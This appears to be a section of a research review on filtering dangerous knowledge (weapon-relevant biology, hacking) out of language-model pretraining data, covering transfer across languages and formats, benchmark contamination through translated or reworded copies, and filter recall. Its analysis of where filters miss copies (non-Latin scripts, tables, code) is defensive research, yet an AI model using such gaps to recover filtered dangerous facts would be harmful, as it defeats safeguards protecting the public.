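The average rises from about 8% in the smaller model to 28% in the larger one. Both models answered nearly all the questions in the form they had been taught, so the larger one improved by using more of the facts in an unpractised form, not by knowing more facts. This is one of the clearer signs in the literature that transfer itself grows with size. But the test compared only two models, neither with more than 1.5 billion parameters, and the gap nearly vanished when both had practised the other forms. If web text provides enough practice, size may make little further difference.

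Even a large model that has had practice answering questions can fail to answer them about facts it has read in articles. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather events in 2024, which were too recent for it to have read before. On questions such as what heat index a town in the Philippines recorded on a certain day, the model was right only 11% of the time after going through the articles 40 times, although it must have seen many questions and answers in its earlier training.

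In nearly 4,000 further experiments on Gemini models, Zhao and colleagues found that articles were among the least effective formats for teaching facts and question-and-answer pairs among the most effective. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. Both findings help explain the 11%, since the articles were long and full of numbers. The test doesn't show whether Gemini had stored the facts and couldn't retrieve them, or had never learned them properly. Zhao and colleagues also expect different results from continued pretraining on larger amounts of text. Neither this experiment nor the one at KAIST reproduces what happens when a filter misses a document, because a model would read that document during pretraining, and in both experiments it learned the new facts afterwards, by fine-tuning.

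### From database entries to ordinary questions

Tables and code differ from prose more than one wording differs from another, but researchers have tested them much less. Several groups have trained models on a fact in one language and tested them in another. Few have taught a model a fact only in a table or code file and then asked about it in prose, and fewer still have done this with models of different sizes. The claim that larger models transfer facts between formats therefore has less evidence than the same claim about languages.

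Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test, now fairly old, in *SKILL*. They trained Google's T5 models on Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or". The researchers trained the models to fill in either the subject or the object of about 35.7 million triples, alternating with ordinary web text. For comparison, they trained other copies on sentences that a program had written from the same triples, such as one about Quentin Tarantino winning the Palme d'Or. They then fine-tuned all the models on ordinary questions and tested them on new questions.

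The models learned facts about as well from triples as from sentences, at least after they had practiced with questions. Averaged over the four sets of questions that best match Wikidata, the copies trained on triples scored higher than those trained on sentences at all three sizes, but by less than one point.

Moiseev and colleagues also report that triples helped larger models more. This is true only for one of their two comparisons. The table gives the average improvement on the same four sets of questions, in percentage points:

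| Parameters | Compared with extra training on web text | Compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 800 million | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 11 billion | 3.7 | 1.7 |

The first column rises steeply because extra web text made the largest model worse, which lowered the baseline for measuring the gain from triples. Compared with the original model, the gain was largest at the middle size. The largest model also trained on the triples for only a fifth as many steps as the others, so its gain might have been bigger with equal training. It is therefore unclear from these results whether transfer from triples grows with size.

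These gains are small partly because the models had already read many of the same facts in web text. The result was clearer with a smaller database of 134,741 triples about films. After the 800-million-parameter model had trained on these triples roughly 380 times, its score on questions that need one fact, such as which films an actor appears in, rose from 24.5% to 71.5%. On questions that need two facts, such as who directed the films that a certain person wrote, its score rose only from 32.7% to 33.6%. The model had learned to answer ordinary questions with facts from the database, but not to combine those facts.

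The set-up made transfer easier than it would be from a real spreadsheet. The models had to fill in subjects as well as objects, which avoids the reversal curse, and fine-tuning gave them practice with questions. A triple also has its relation in plain words beside the two things it connects, while the heading that explains a number in a spreadsheet may be hundreds of rows above it.

### From code to descriptions

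A model can learn a fact from code that only implies it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 96,000 short documents, many of which were Python files that gave the input and output of a function with a meaningless name. One function divided its input by three and rounded down, so it turned 19 into 6, but no file included that definition. When asked in English what each function computes, GPT-3.5 could write the correct definition of most of the simple functions, but had more trouble with ones that multiply and then add. It could also work out an input from an output, so the reversal curse did not apply here, probably because the model already knew how to invert simple arithmetic.

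The definitions that GPT-3.5 wrote were lines of Python, so they don't show transfer from code to prose. A coin-flip task comes closer to showing it. The researchers fine-tuned models on Python files containing the results of simulated coin flips, then asked in English how likely the coin was to land heads. The models' answers were often wrong, but they consistently gave 0.8 a higher probability when the coin's true bias was 0.8 than when it was 0.7. From this difference, the researchers could tell the two kinds of coin apart in 22 of 24 fine-tuned models.

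In both tasks, the model had to infer something from many examples, about 5,000 for each function. A missed code file would more likely state a fact outright, perhaps in a comment or a list of values. A model might learn such a fact more easily, but these experiments don't test that.

Treutlein and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model could reconstruct a censored fact. In one task, GPT-3.5 read only the distances and directions between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". It then named the hidden city 56% of the time on average, across five cities including Paris. A filter that removes every statement of a fact could in principle fail in the same way, because the remaining documents imply the fact. The researchers thought it unlikely that models of the time (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old) could do this with dangerous knowledge, which would take much more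 complicated reasoning.

Treutlein and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. They left out the task in which GPT-3.5 defined functions, because training GPT-4 on it would have cost too much. GPT-4 did better on all four. In three of them, including the coins, it was no better than GPT-3.5 at the task it had been trained on, so its advantage came from making more use of what it had learned, rather than from learning the training examples better. This is evidence about the share. But OpenAI has not disclosed how large the models are, and they may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them. Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the ability may improve with scale.

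Finished models also have trouble using the same knowledge in different kinds of code. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, asked 15 models to write 77 well-known algorithms in seven programming languages. The models, most of which had between 7 and 34 billion parameters, succeeded in 41.2% of cases. Success varied a lot between programming languages but little with model size. It also depended on the layout of the input. For example, an algorithm for finding routes between towns can receive the road map as a list of roads or as a grid with a row and a column for each town. Changing from the list to the grid lowered success by more than 10 points for the same model and algorithm.

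This is weak evidence about facts. The models had probably read these algorithms in several programming languages, and a small mistake in Rust can make a program fail even if the model remembers the algorithm perfectly. The models also came from different developers. Still, if larger models were much better at moving knowledge between formats, one would expect to see some sign of it here.

### From a description to an action

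A person who reads that a machine needs cleaning with alcohol can act on that description. For a dangerous procedure, whether a model can do the same matters more than whether it can repeat the description. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested this with seven invented chatbots. The researchers trained a model on short descriptions of the chatbots, such as that Pangolin answers in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin's replies. They then asked it a question in English, told it to reply as Pangolin, and checked whether it replied in German.

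As with the invented biographies, varied wording helped more than repetition. When GPT-3 read 300 copies of the same description of each chatbot, it behaved as described at most 6% of the time, which Berglund and colleagues attribute to noise. When it read 300 different wordings of each description instead, it scored 17%. Without either kind of training, it scored 2%. Examples of how three other chatbots behaved raised the score further, but only if the model had also read varied descriptions.

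Performance rose with size across four GPT-3 models and two of Meta's LLaMA models, and the pattern held for different prompts and for a second set of tasks. Larger models mostly improved at acting on the chatbot descriptions rather than recalling them. With enough training text, even the smallest model could say what each chatbot was supposed to do, though larger models needed less text to learn it. Some of the increase is unrelated to transfer, because small models were worse at the tasks even when the description was in the prompt.

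The task became much harder when the model had to combine two documents, one saying that a company called Latent made Pangolin and another saying that Pangolin answers in German. The best score was 9%, from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters.

A developer who tests a filter on a small model should therefore ask the model to state the filtered facts as well as use them. If the filter missed a document, the small model may be able to repeat the document's contents long before it can use them, so testing only practical ability could make the filter look better than it is.

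## What do leaked test questions show about translated and reworded copies?

A benchmark is a fair test only if the model has not read its questions and answers beforehand, so developers search their training data for test questions and delete what they find. If they miss some, the benchmark is contaminated, and a model can score well by remembering answers. Removing test questions is similar to filtering out dangerous facts, except that developers know exactly which text to remove and can easily test whether the model learned from the copies they missed.

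Most of these filters look for matching words. *FLUX* (2026), for example, searched about 62 million documents for questions from nine benchmarks and flagged only 243. A search for matching words can't find a translation, so a low count like this doesn't show that the data is clean.

Many exact copies of test questions also get into training data. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, let four recent models keep writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark word for word, compared with 9% for a DeepSeek model. This method counts only exact matches, so it would miss anything a model had learned from a translation.

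### Test questions in translation

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, contaminated two models on purpose. They used Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, to translate MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They then continued the pretraining of Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5 on one translation at a time, going through it 36 times, and asked the original questions in English:

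| Test questions in the training text | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Qwen 1.5 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 60.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 77.5% |
| Italian | 79.9% | 75.0% |
| French | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| German | 65.3% | 73.2% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 62.0% |
| Japanese | 66.2% | 62.3% |

The gains in the table run from about 1 to 17 points, though Yao and colleagues describe a consistent gain of 5 to 10. The four European languages added an average of 12 points in Llama and 15 in Qwen, while the three Asian languages added 5 and 4. The researchers suggest that European languages share more word fragments with English or divide up concepts more similarly. Llama 3 may also have translated better into Spanish than into Korean. Single results are noisy. For example, German added 13 points in Qwen but only 1 in Llama.

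The gains were much larger on MathQA, a set of math questions, where Llama's score rose from 42% to between 82% and 95%. But most of the answers are numbers, which are written the same way in all these languages, so the model had little to transfer from one language to another.

Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, ran a similar experiment with Arabic. They fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on English practice questions, together with Arabic translations of 10%, 50% or all of the MMLU test questions. In all four models, accuracy in English rose with each increase in the share of translated test questions. Adding the full Arabic test set raised accuracy by 11.3 points in Mistral 7B and 2.8 points in a small Qwen 3 model, compared with adding no Arabic. Two standard methods of detecting contamination, applied to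 the English questions, mostly missed it.

Some of this gain probably didn't come from remembering answers. Abbas and colleagues added the Arabic questions to a fixed set of English ones, so the models that saw more Arabic also had more training. The smallest Llama model went from 33.2% to 38.1% after reading only a tenth of the test questions in Arabic. To gain 4.9 points from those questions alone, it would have had to correct nearly three-quarters of its mistakes on them. Yet after reading all the test questions, it had corrected only about 15% of its mistakes. Much of the early gain more likely came from extra practice with multiple-choice questions.

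### Reworded questions and rewritten code

A copy of a test question in another form can get past a filter and still raise scores. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a strong language model reword test questions until a search for matching words no longer found them. They then trained Llama 2 on the reworded questions for 16 passes. The 7-billion-parameter version's score on MMLU rose from 45.3% to 88.5%, or to 82.0% when the answer options were reworded too.

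They also translated the questions into Chinese. The same model scored 91.1% when the answer options stayed in English and 74.3% when they were translated too. With English options, the model could memorise the English answers directly, so only the 74.3% score tests transfer from Chinese. That score is still a gain of 29 points, compared with 7 for Chinese in Yao and colleagues' Llama 3. A better translation may explain part of the difference, and Llama 2 also had more room to improve.

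Yang and colleagues' programming test is one of the few on transfer between formats. HumanEval asks a model to complete a program in Python. The researchers trained CodeLlama on solutions that they had reworded in Python or translated into other programming languages:

| Training copies | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java | 59.8% | 67.1% |
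| Reworded Python | 67.7% | 81.1% |

Here the model has to write the answer rather than pick it from a list. Five translations helped far more than one, much as varied wordings did in the experiments with invented biographies. But the experiment didn't include a comparison with problems left out of the training data, so some of the gain may come from general practice at programming.

### How common reworded copies are

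In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for copies of test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had filtered out test questions in the usual way. The researchers call a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, however different the wording.

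Researchers searched all the data used in the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program picked out the texts closest in meaning to each test question, and a separate language model checked whether they were duplicates. All the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the harder problems from the programming site CodeForces. The checking model missed some duplicates that people had labelled, so the true CodeForces figure is probably higher.

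The researchers then ran the filters that several developers have described on these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. These figures understate how well the filters work, because Olmo's developers had already removed the easy-to-find copies. They are also weak evidence of how many copies of a rare laboratory method a filter would miss, because some test questions are common tasks. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do all the time without having seen the test.

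To estimate the natural rate of duplication, Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the 0.1% of training examples closest to each MBPP exercise. About 40% of these were duplicates, so the rate is

0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or 4 in every 10,000 examples. They recreated this rate with MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles with no duplicates in the data they had searched. They wrote four duplicates for each of 125 puzzles, mixed them into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, and tested the models on those puzzles and on 125 others. The table shows how far the models were ahead of copies trained without duplicates after ten passes through the data, in percentage points:

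| Model | Puzzles with duplicates | Other puzzles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7 billion) | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion) | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

The middle column shows that duplicates raise scores even on puzzles they don't cover, which matters for the fairness of benchmarks. The last column matters more for filtering, because getting better at a type of puzzle is a skill rather than knowledge of particular facts. Only 3 to 6 points of the gain were specific to puzzles the models had read in another form.

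MBPP gave a similar result. Training on exact copies of half the exercises raised Olmo's accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 points on the other. With semantic duplicates, the gains were 8.7 and 7.2 points. The extra gain on the duplicated half thus shrank from about 14 points to 1.5, which is within the margin of error. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

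### Recognising an answer and producing it

A model can score higher on a multiple-choice test without understanding the questions better. Yao and colleagues showed this by replacing each question's wrong options with right answers to other questions. This makes the test easier for a model that understands the questions, because most of the new options are unrelated to the question being asked. The original Llama 3's score rose from 63.8% to 90.1%. The score of the copy trained on the Spanish test fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, and that of the copy trained on the French test fell from 79.2% to 36.5%.

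These models seem to have learned that certain answers were right without firmly linking them to their questions, so they did worse when all four options were familiar answers. This familiarity carried over from French to English, but it would be of little use for answering an open question.

The models trained on translations also rarely reproduced the English text. Given a question, the Llama trained on the English test wrote out the answer options with 73% accuracy, while those trained on translations did so with 2–5% accuracy. This measure is strict for them, because a good translation back into English would seldom match the original word for word.

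Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, tested written answers more directly by training small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test with worked solutions. The models solved almost nothing with ten copies or fewer, but scored close to the maximum with about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the same numbers, scores fell to practically zero at every model size, even after 316 copies.

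This is the best evidence against treating contamination as a sign of easy transfer. The models had memorised the solutions but still couldn't retrieve them from a reworded question in the same language. However, the models were very small, and all the copies were worded identically, which also prevented retrieval in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. A long solution is also harder to reproduce than a name or a temperature. And even a single copy made the solutions noticeably more predictable to the models, though they needed far more copies to write them out.

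When translating, models can produce memorised text in response to a prompt in a different language. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Bloomz, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on FLORES, a set of sentences that exists in hundreds of languages. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Bloomz scored far too well on FLORES sentences, often above 60 when translating into Tamil, because it was reciting Tamil sentences it had memorised. On other English–Tamil texts, it scored close to zero.

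The prompt didn't have to match the text the model had read. Given a paraphrased Vietnamese sentence, Bloomz still produced a Tamil translation with a BLEU score of 62. It also scored above 10 in a few languages when translating from Ewe and Māori, which it was not trained on. To check that this could happen with unfamiliar language pairs, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on FLORES sentences translated between English and ten other languages. Its scores rose for most pairs that did not include English, by up to 16 points.

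However, the model answered in a language in which it had read the answer. Skow and colleagues found a similar limit in their work with invented authors, where models did better when the question was translated than when they had to answer in a new language. If a filter misses a Tamil document, asking for an answer in Tamil may be the easiest way to get at its contents.

Leaked tests also give a model advantages that an ordinary missed document wouldn't. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching very large collections of text, found that most contaminated test entries appear with both question and answer word for word, so the model reads those facts in almost the same form as the test uses. A dangerous fact in an article comes without a question, and Zhao and colleagues found that articles are among the least effective formats for teaching facts. The researchers who added translated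 or reworded questions also repeated them many times, whereas a model might read a missed copy only once.

### Larger models and leaked questions

Early studies such as *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models seem to benefit more from contamination. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025). They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on the same 325 billion tokens, after removing about a tenth of their translation test because it was already in the data. They then resumed training from earlier points with 1, 10 or 100 copies of the remaining test sentences mixed in.

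When each copy contained a sentence together with its translation, scores rose by up to 9 BLEU points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much as the smaller one, and a single copy also affected it more. When the copies contained only the original sentences or only the translations, neither model gained consistently, and adding more copies made little difference.

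The 2.5-fold difference is evidence about memory more than transfer, because the pairs gave the models the answer in the form the test required. In a more relevant version of the experiment, the researchers put each sentence and its translation in separate places in the training data, so the model had to connect them itself. This inflated scores more than the translations alone did, and the extra gain was larger in the 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that larger models are better at linking two versions of the same content. But both versions were in the data, so the model didn't have to produce anything it had read only in another language.

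There are other reasons for caution. Kocyigit and colleagues trained each model from only one starting point, and equal differences in BLEU don't correspond to equal differences in quality. They also trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 325 tokens per parameter and the larger one on only about 41, which could affect the comparison because further training can make a model forget.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured this forgetting with exact copies of multiple-choice questions. When all models read 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 in one with 1.6 billion. When the training text grew in proportion to model size, the gain rose from about 6 points in the smallest model to 16 in one with 774 million parameters, and stayed at 16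 in the largest. In a separate test with OLMo-7B, four copies added 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after further training on fresh text. Commercial models usually read far more text per parameter than the small models in this study, so a few early copies may add little to their final accuracy. Kocyigit and colleagues found that copies scattered throughout training have a longer-lasting effect.

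There is hardly any evidence on whether model size changes the effect of training on translated or reworded test questions. Yao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and say it is unclear whether their result holds at other sizes. Yang and colleagues compared Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training on the fully Chinese version of MMLU raised the smaller model's English score by 29 points and the larger one's by 26. Training on solutions in C raised scores on the Python test by 13 points for the smaller CodeLlama and 12 for the larger. The larger models gained 10 points more than the smaller ones from reworded Python, and 4 points more from the mixture of five programming languages. The comparison doesn't clearly show that transfer between languages or formats grows with size, though the two sizes are not very far apart.

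Some copies that a filter misses may have no effect, even in the larger models. Kocyigit and colleagues added test sentences in Wolof, Yoruba and Achinese, three languages that were almost absent from the rest of their training data. Even with 100 copies, each paired with its English translation, the 8-billion-parameter model scored below 2 BLEU points. A model apparently needs some ability in a language before it can learn from a document in it, so a developer checking a filter could reasonably start with the languages the model handles well.

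## What do filters miss, and does a missed copy matter more in larger models?

A filter for dangerous knowledge has to recognise a whole subject, however people write about it, unlike a search for leaked test questions. What the filter catches therefore depends heavily on the examples its builders gave it.

### A filter for dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues published one of the few detailed designs for such a filter. They wanted to train models that knew little of the biology relevant to weapons. To measure this they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related but fairly harmless knowledge. Its makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on the unwanted subjects and 66,360 on general biology. The filter works in four steps:

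1. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, reads 15,231 of the papers on unwanted subjects and lists scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, it checks that each term is relevant to biological risk on its own.
2. The researchers keep a term only if at least 40% of its appearances are in papers on the unwanted subjects. This leaves 6,178 terms, such as "memory B cells" and "Aedes albopictus", the name of a mosquito.
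3. A program searches every document for these terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data without further checks. About 92% of the web pages passed at this step.
4. A classifier called ModernBERT scores the remaining documents in chunks, from 0 to 1. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter removes the document.

The researchers chose this very low threshold because they would rather lose harmless documents than keep unwanted ones. At this threshold, the filter removed 5% of the documents in the last stage of training, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5. They also tested a stricter version that skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more terms. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

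They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on biology and on general knowledge. Guessing would give 25% on each test:

| Training text | Biology, all options shown | Biology, options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Filtered by keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Filtered by keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

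The filtered models scored at the level of guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. When they saw all four options, they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have learned something from documents the filter missed, worked out some answers from general biology, or been good at spotting plausible options. The researchers had left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but this won't have removed every clue.

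### What a recall of 98% covers

The keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents in O'Brien and colleagues' test set. Its precision was 44% to 58%, so roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier then clears some of the flagged documents, which raises precision but can only lower recall.

The 98% is less reassuring than it seems, because the test couldn't reveal a web page that the keyword list had missed. Of the 10,809 unwanted documents in the test set, 2,444 were scientific papers and 7,338 were versions of papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The other 1,027 were web pages, which the researchers had picked from pages the list had already flagged. The published figures fit this, since the list caught 98.02% of the papers and rewrites and 98.21% of the whole set, which means it caught practically all the web pages.

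So the figure applies to English scientific papers and closely related text. O'Brien and colleagues added the rewrites because, as they acknowledge, nearly all their labelled examples were papers and the same knowledge could appear in many other forms. But the rewrites changed only the style. The web pages came from an English collection, and the test set had no separate category for translations, tables or code.

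Such a filter would probably do worse on other languages, tables and code. "Aedes albopictus" is spelled the same in German and Spanish articles, so the keyword list would catch some text in those languages. It would catch much less in Russian or Korean, where writers use another script for most terms. A short table or code file may contain only one of the listed terms, and a document needs at least two to be flagged. Lowering the classifier's threshold wouldn't help with any of these missed documents, because they never reach the classifier.

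### Other languages in "English" training text

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language detector over six collections of supposedly English training text and found other languages in all of them. Text in other languages made up less than 1% of each collection, but this came to as many as 406 million tokens in the large ones. C4, one of the six, contained such text even though its developers had used a classifier to exclude it.

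Blevins and Zettlemoyer also read 200 of the detected lines from each collection. Most were entirely non-English, and a few gave the same phrase in English and another language side by side. They think it is probably impossible to remove all non-English text from a large web crawl.

Models learn from these traces. The more text in a language the model RoBERTa was accidentally trained on, the better it could label parts of speech in that language, with a correlation of 0.59 in the smaller version and 0.67 in the larger one. Rathi and Radford also mention that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. These are skills rather than facts, but they could help a model learn from a page the filter missed in the same language.

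O'Brien and colleagues' experiment used 500 billion tokens of web text. If 0.1% of that were in other languages, it would amount to 500 million tokens. Little of it would be about viruses, so the filter might miss few copies in any one language. The problem is larger for commercial models, because their developers deliberately add text in other languages.

### Why some languages get less filtering

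Filters can cover languages unevenly for ordinary reasons. In *Aurora-M*, Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 15 billion parameters on English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese, Vietnamese and code. They used a classifier to keep good-quality English web pages and trained similar ones for the other languages, but dropped the Finnish one because it would have left too little text. They used another classifier to remove some of the common kinds of web page and make room for rarer kinds, such as poetry, but only in English because their multilingual classifiers were too slow.

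Neither of these was a safety filter, but a developer building one would face the same shortage of text in small languages and the same pressure to keep computing costs down.

*Apertus* (2025), which presents an open multilingual model, describes a filter for toxic text in Chinese, English and seven other European languages. The filter removes the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language. Removing a fixed share limits recall where unwanted text is common. If 10% of the documents in a language were toxic, the filter could catch at most half of them.

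Filters that cover many languages are technically feasible. According to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), classifiers that pick out good-quality text began as English-only tools, and later versions cover 17, 20 or over 100 languages. One way to build them is to machine-translate the labelled examples. A developer could build a filter for papers on dangerous biology the same way.

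*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that screens users' prompts rather than training data, but the problem is similar. A version trained only on English missed harmful prompts far more often when they were translated. When the developers added translations of only the harmful examples, the classifier began to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". They fixed this by including harmless examples in every language too.

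O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several commercial developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, mention filtering harmful text out of their pretraining data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. For code, the closest published evidence comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who studied leaked programming problems and found that no common filter removed more than 6.5% of the remaining reworded copies.

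### Hacking knowledge in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, said in October 2026 that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

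Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot removed security-related text from mid-training, a stage after general pretraining, and removed security tasks from the later reinforcement learning. It kept general programming tasks. Maier also says the announcement gives no other information about the training data, so outsiders can't tell which human languages, programming languages or file types the removal covered.

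The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved most of the tasks. Missed documents could explain part of that success, and so could general programming practice, since someone who understands code well can find many flaws without having read about hacking. The model also shares its base with Kimi K3, so it had probably read a lot about security during pretraining. Exploiting software is mostly a skill, so the result is a poor guide to how well filtering works on facts. It does show that a developer can remove a category of text without removing most of the related ability.

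### Where the missed copies are

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 10,360 documents state a dangerous fact, and that the filter's recall falls with the rarity of the form:

| Form | Copies | Recall | Missed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |
| Russian pages | 300 | 80% | 60 |
| Korean pages | 40 | 30% | 28 |
| Tables or code files | 20 | 10% | 18 |
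| All | 10,360 | 98% | 206 |

The overall recall is 98%, the same as O'Brien and colleagues measured for their keyword list. Forms other than English prose held only 3.5% of the copies before filtering, but they account for 106 of the 206 missed copies. If the developer raises the English filter's recall to 99.9%, 116 copies remain. If the developer instead leaves the English filter alone and raises recall to 95% in all the other forms, 118 remain.

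Experiments on transfer suggest that some copies are more useful to the model than others, which a count of copies doesn't show. In Gaber and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, reading a fact once in Arabic was about 6% as helpful for English questions as reading it once in English. If the same were true of Russian and Korean, the 88 missed pages in those languages would be worth about 5 English pages to someone who asks in English, and improving the English filter would matter far more to that person. Someone who asks in Russian would still get the full benefit of the 60 Russian pages.

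### Filtering words instead of documents

A larger model might learn more from the same 206 copies. The best evidence on how filtering works at different model sizes comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

They compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that removes single tokens. The token filter can keep an article about growing vegetables in water while deleting its remark about salmonella. To build it, they found about 600 features in Google's Gemma 2 model that respond to medical text. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the training text.

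They express the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = (compute spent on the filtered model) ÷ (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

An unfiltered model could match the largest document-filtered model on medical text with about a thirtieth of the compute, and the largest token-filtered model with less than a seven-thousandth. This gap grew with model size for both filters, and Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering becomes more effective with scale.

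The document filter probably had a weaker effect because it left in medical sentences from documents that were mostly about something else. A bad classifier was not the cause, since its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.94 on its own task, compared with 0.89 for the token classifier. A filter can therefore catch nearly all the documents on a topic and still let through many statements of a fact.

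It would also be easy to misread the growing slowdown as meaning that larger filtered models know less medicine. They know more. Suppose that a model's loss on medical text falls with compute *C* as *aC*<sup>−b</sup> without filtering and as *aC*<sup>−b′</sup> with it, where *b*′ is smaller than *b*. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = *C*<sup>1 − b′/b</sup>

which grows as *C* grows. With *b* = 0.10 and *b*′ = 0.05, a model trained with a million units of compute has a slowdown of 1,000. With a hundred million units, the slowdown is 10,000, but the loss has fallen by about a fifth. The filtered model has become better at medicine in absolute terms while dropping further behind an unfiltered model of its own size. This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtered models improve on medical text more slowly as compute increases.

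Which of the two matters depends on the developer's aim. The slowdown is a sensible measure if the developer wants a public model to lag behind the best available. But if the model should be unable to explain a particular method, it doesn't matter how much better an unfiltered model would have been.

### When the filter makes mistakes

Rathi and Radford also tested how much a filter's mistakes matter by flipping some of its labels at random, in models with up to 521 million parameters. Even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Adding a few more errors sharply reduced the slowdown from filtering, and further errors reduced it less.

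They found that a developer can compensate by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes nearly all the medical text along with much harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though general performance suffers somewhat at any given size. This works only if the classifier gives the missed text at least a moderately high score. If a classifier that wasn't trained on Korean gives a Korean medical page a score of almost zero, the developer would have to remove nearly everything to catch that page.

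Random errors are also an easier test than the errors a real filter is likely to make. Suppose a filter misses 10% of the unwanted tokens. If the misses are scattered at random, the name of a thing and the fact about it both survive in only about 1% of statements. If the misses are all in one language that makes up 10% of the unwanted text, every statement in that language survives, so the model can learn from ten times as many complete statements at the same error rate.

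Token classifiers trained on rough labels did nearly as well as those trained on precise ones, and a strong token classifier outperformed the weaker one that had labelled its training data. Document classifiers did not outperform the weaker classifiers that had labelled theirs. The token classifier results are encouraging for languages with few labelled examples, but the experiments used English educational web pages, so they did not test whether a token classifier could make up for a lack of labels in Korean.

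### Keeping unwanted knowledge in one place

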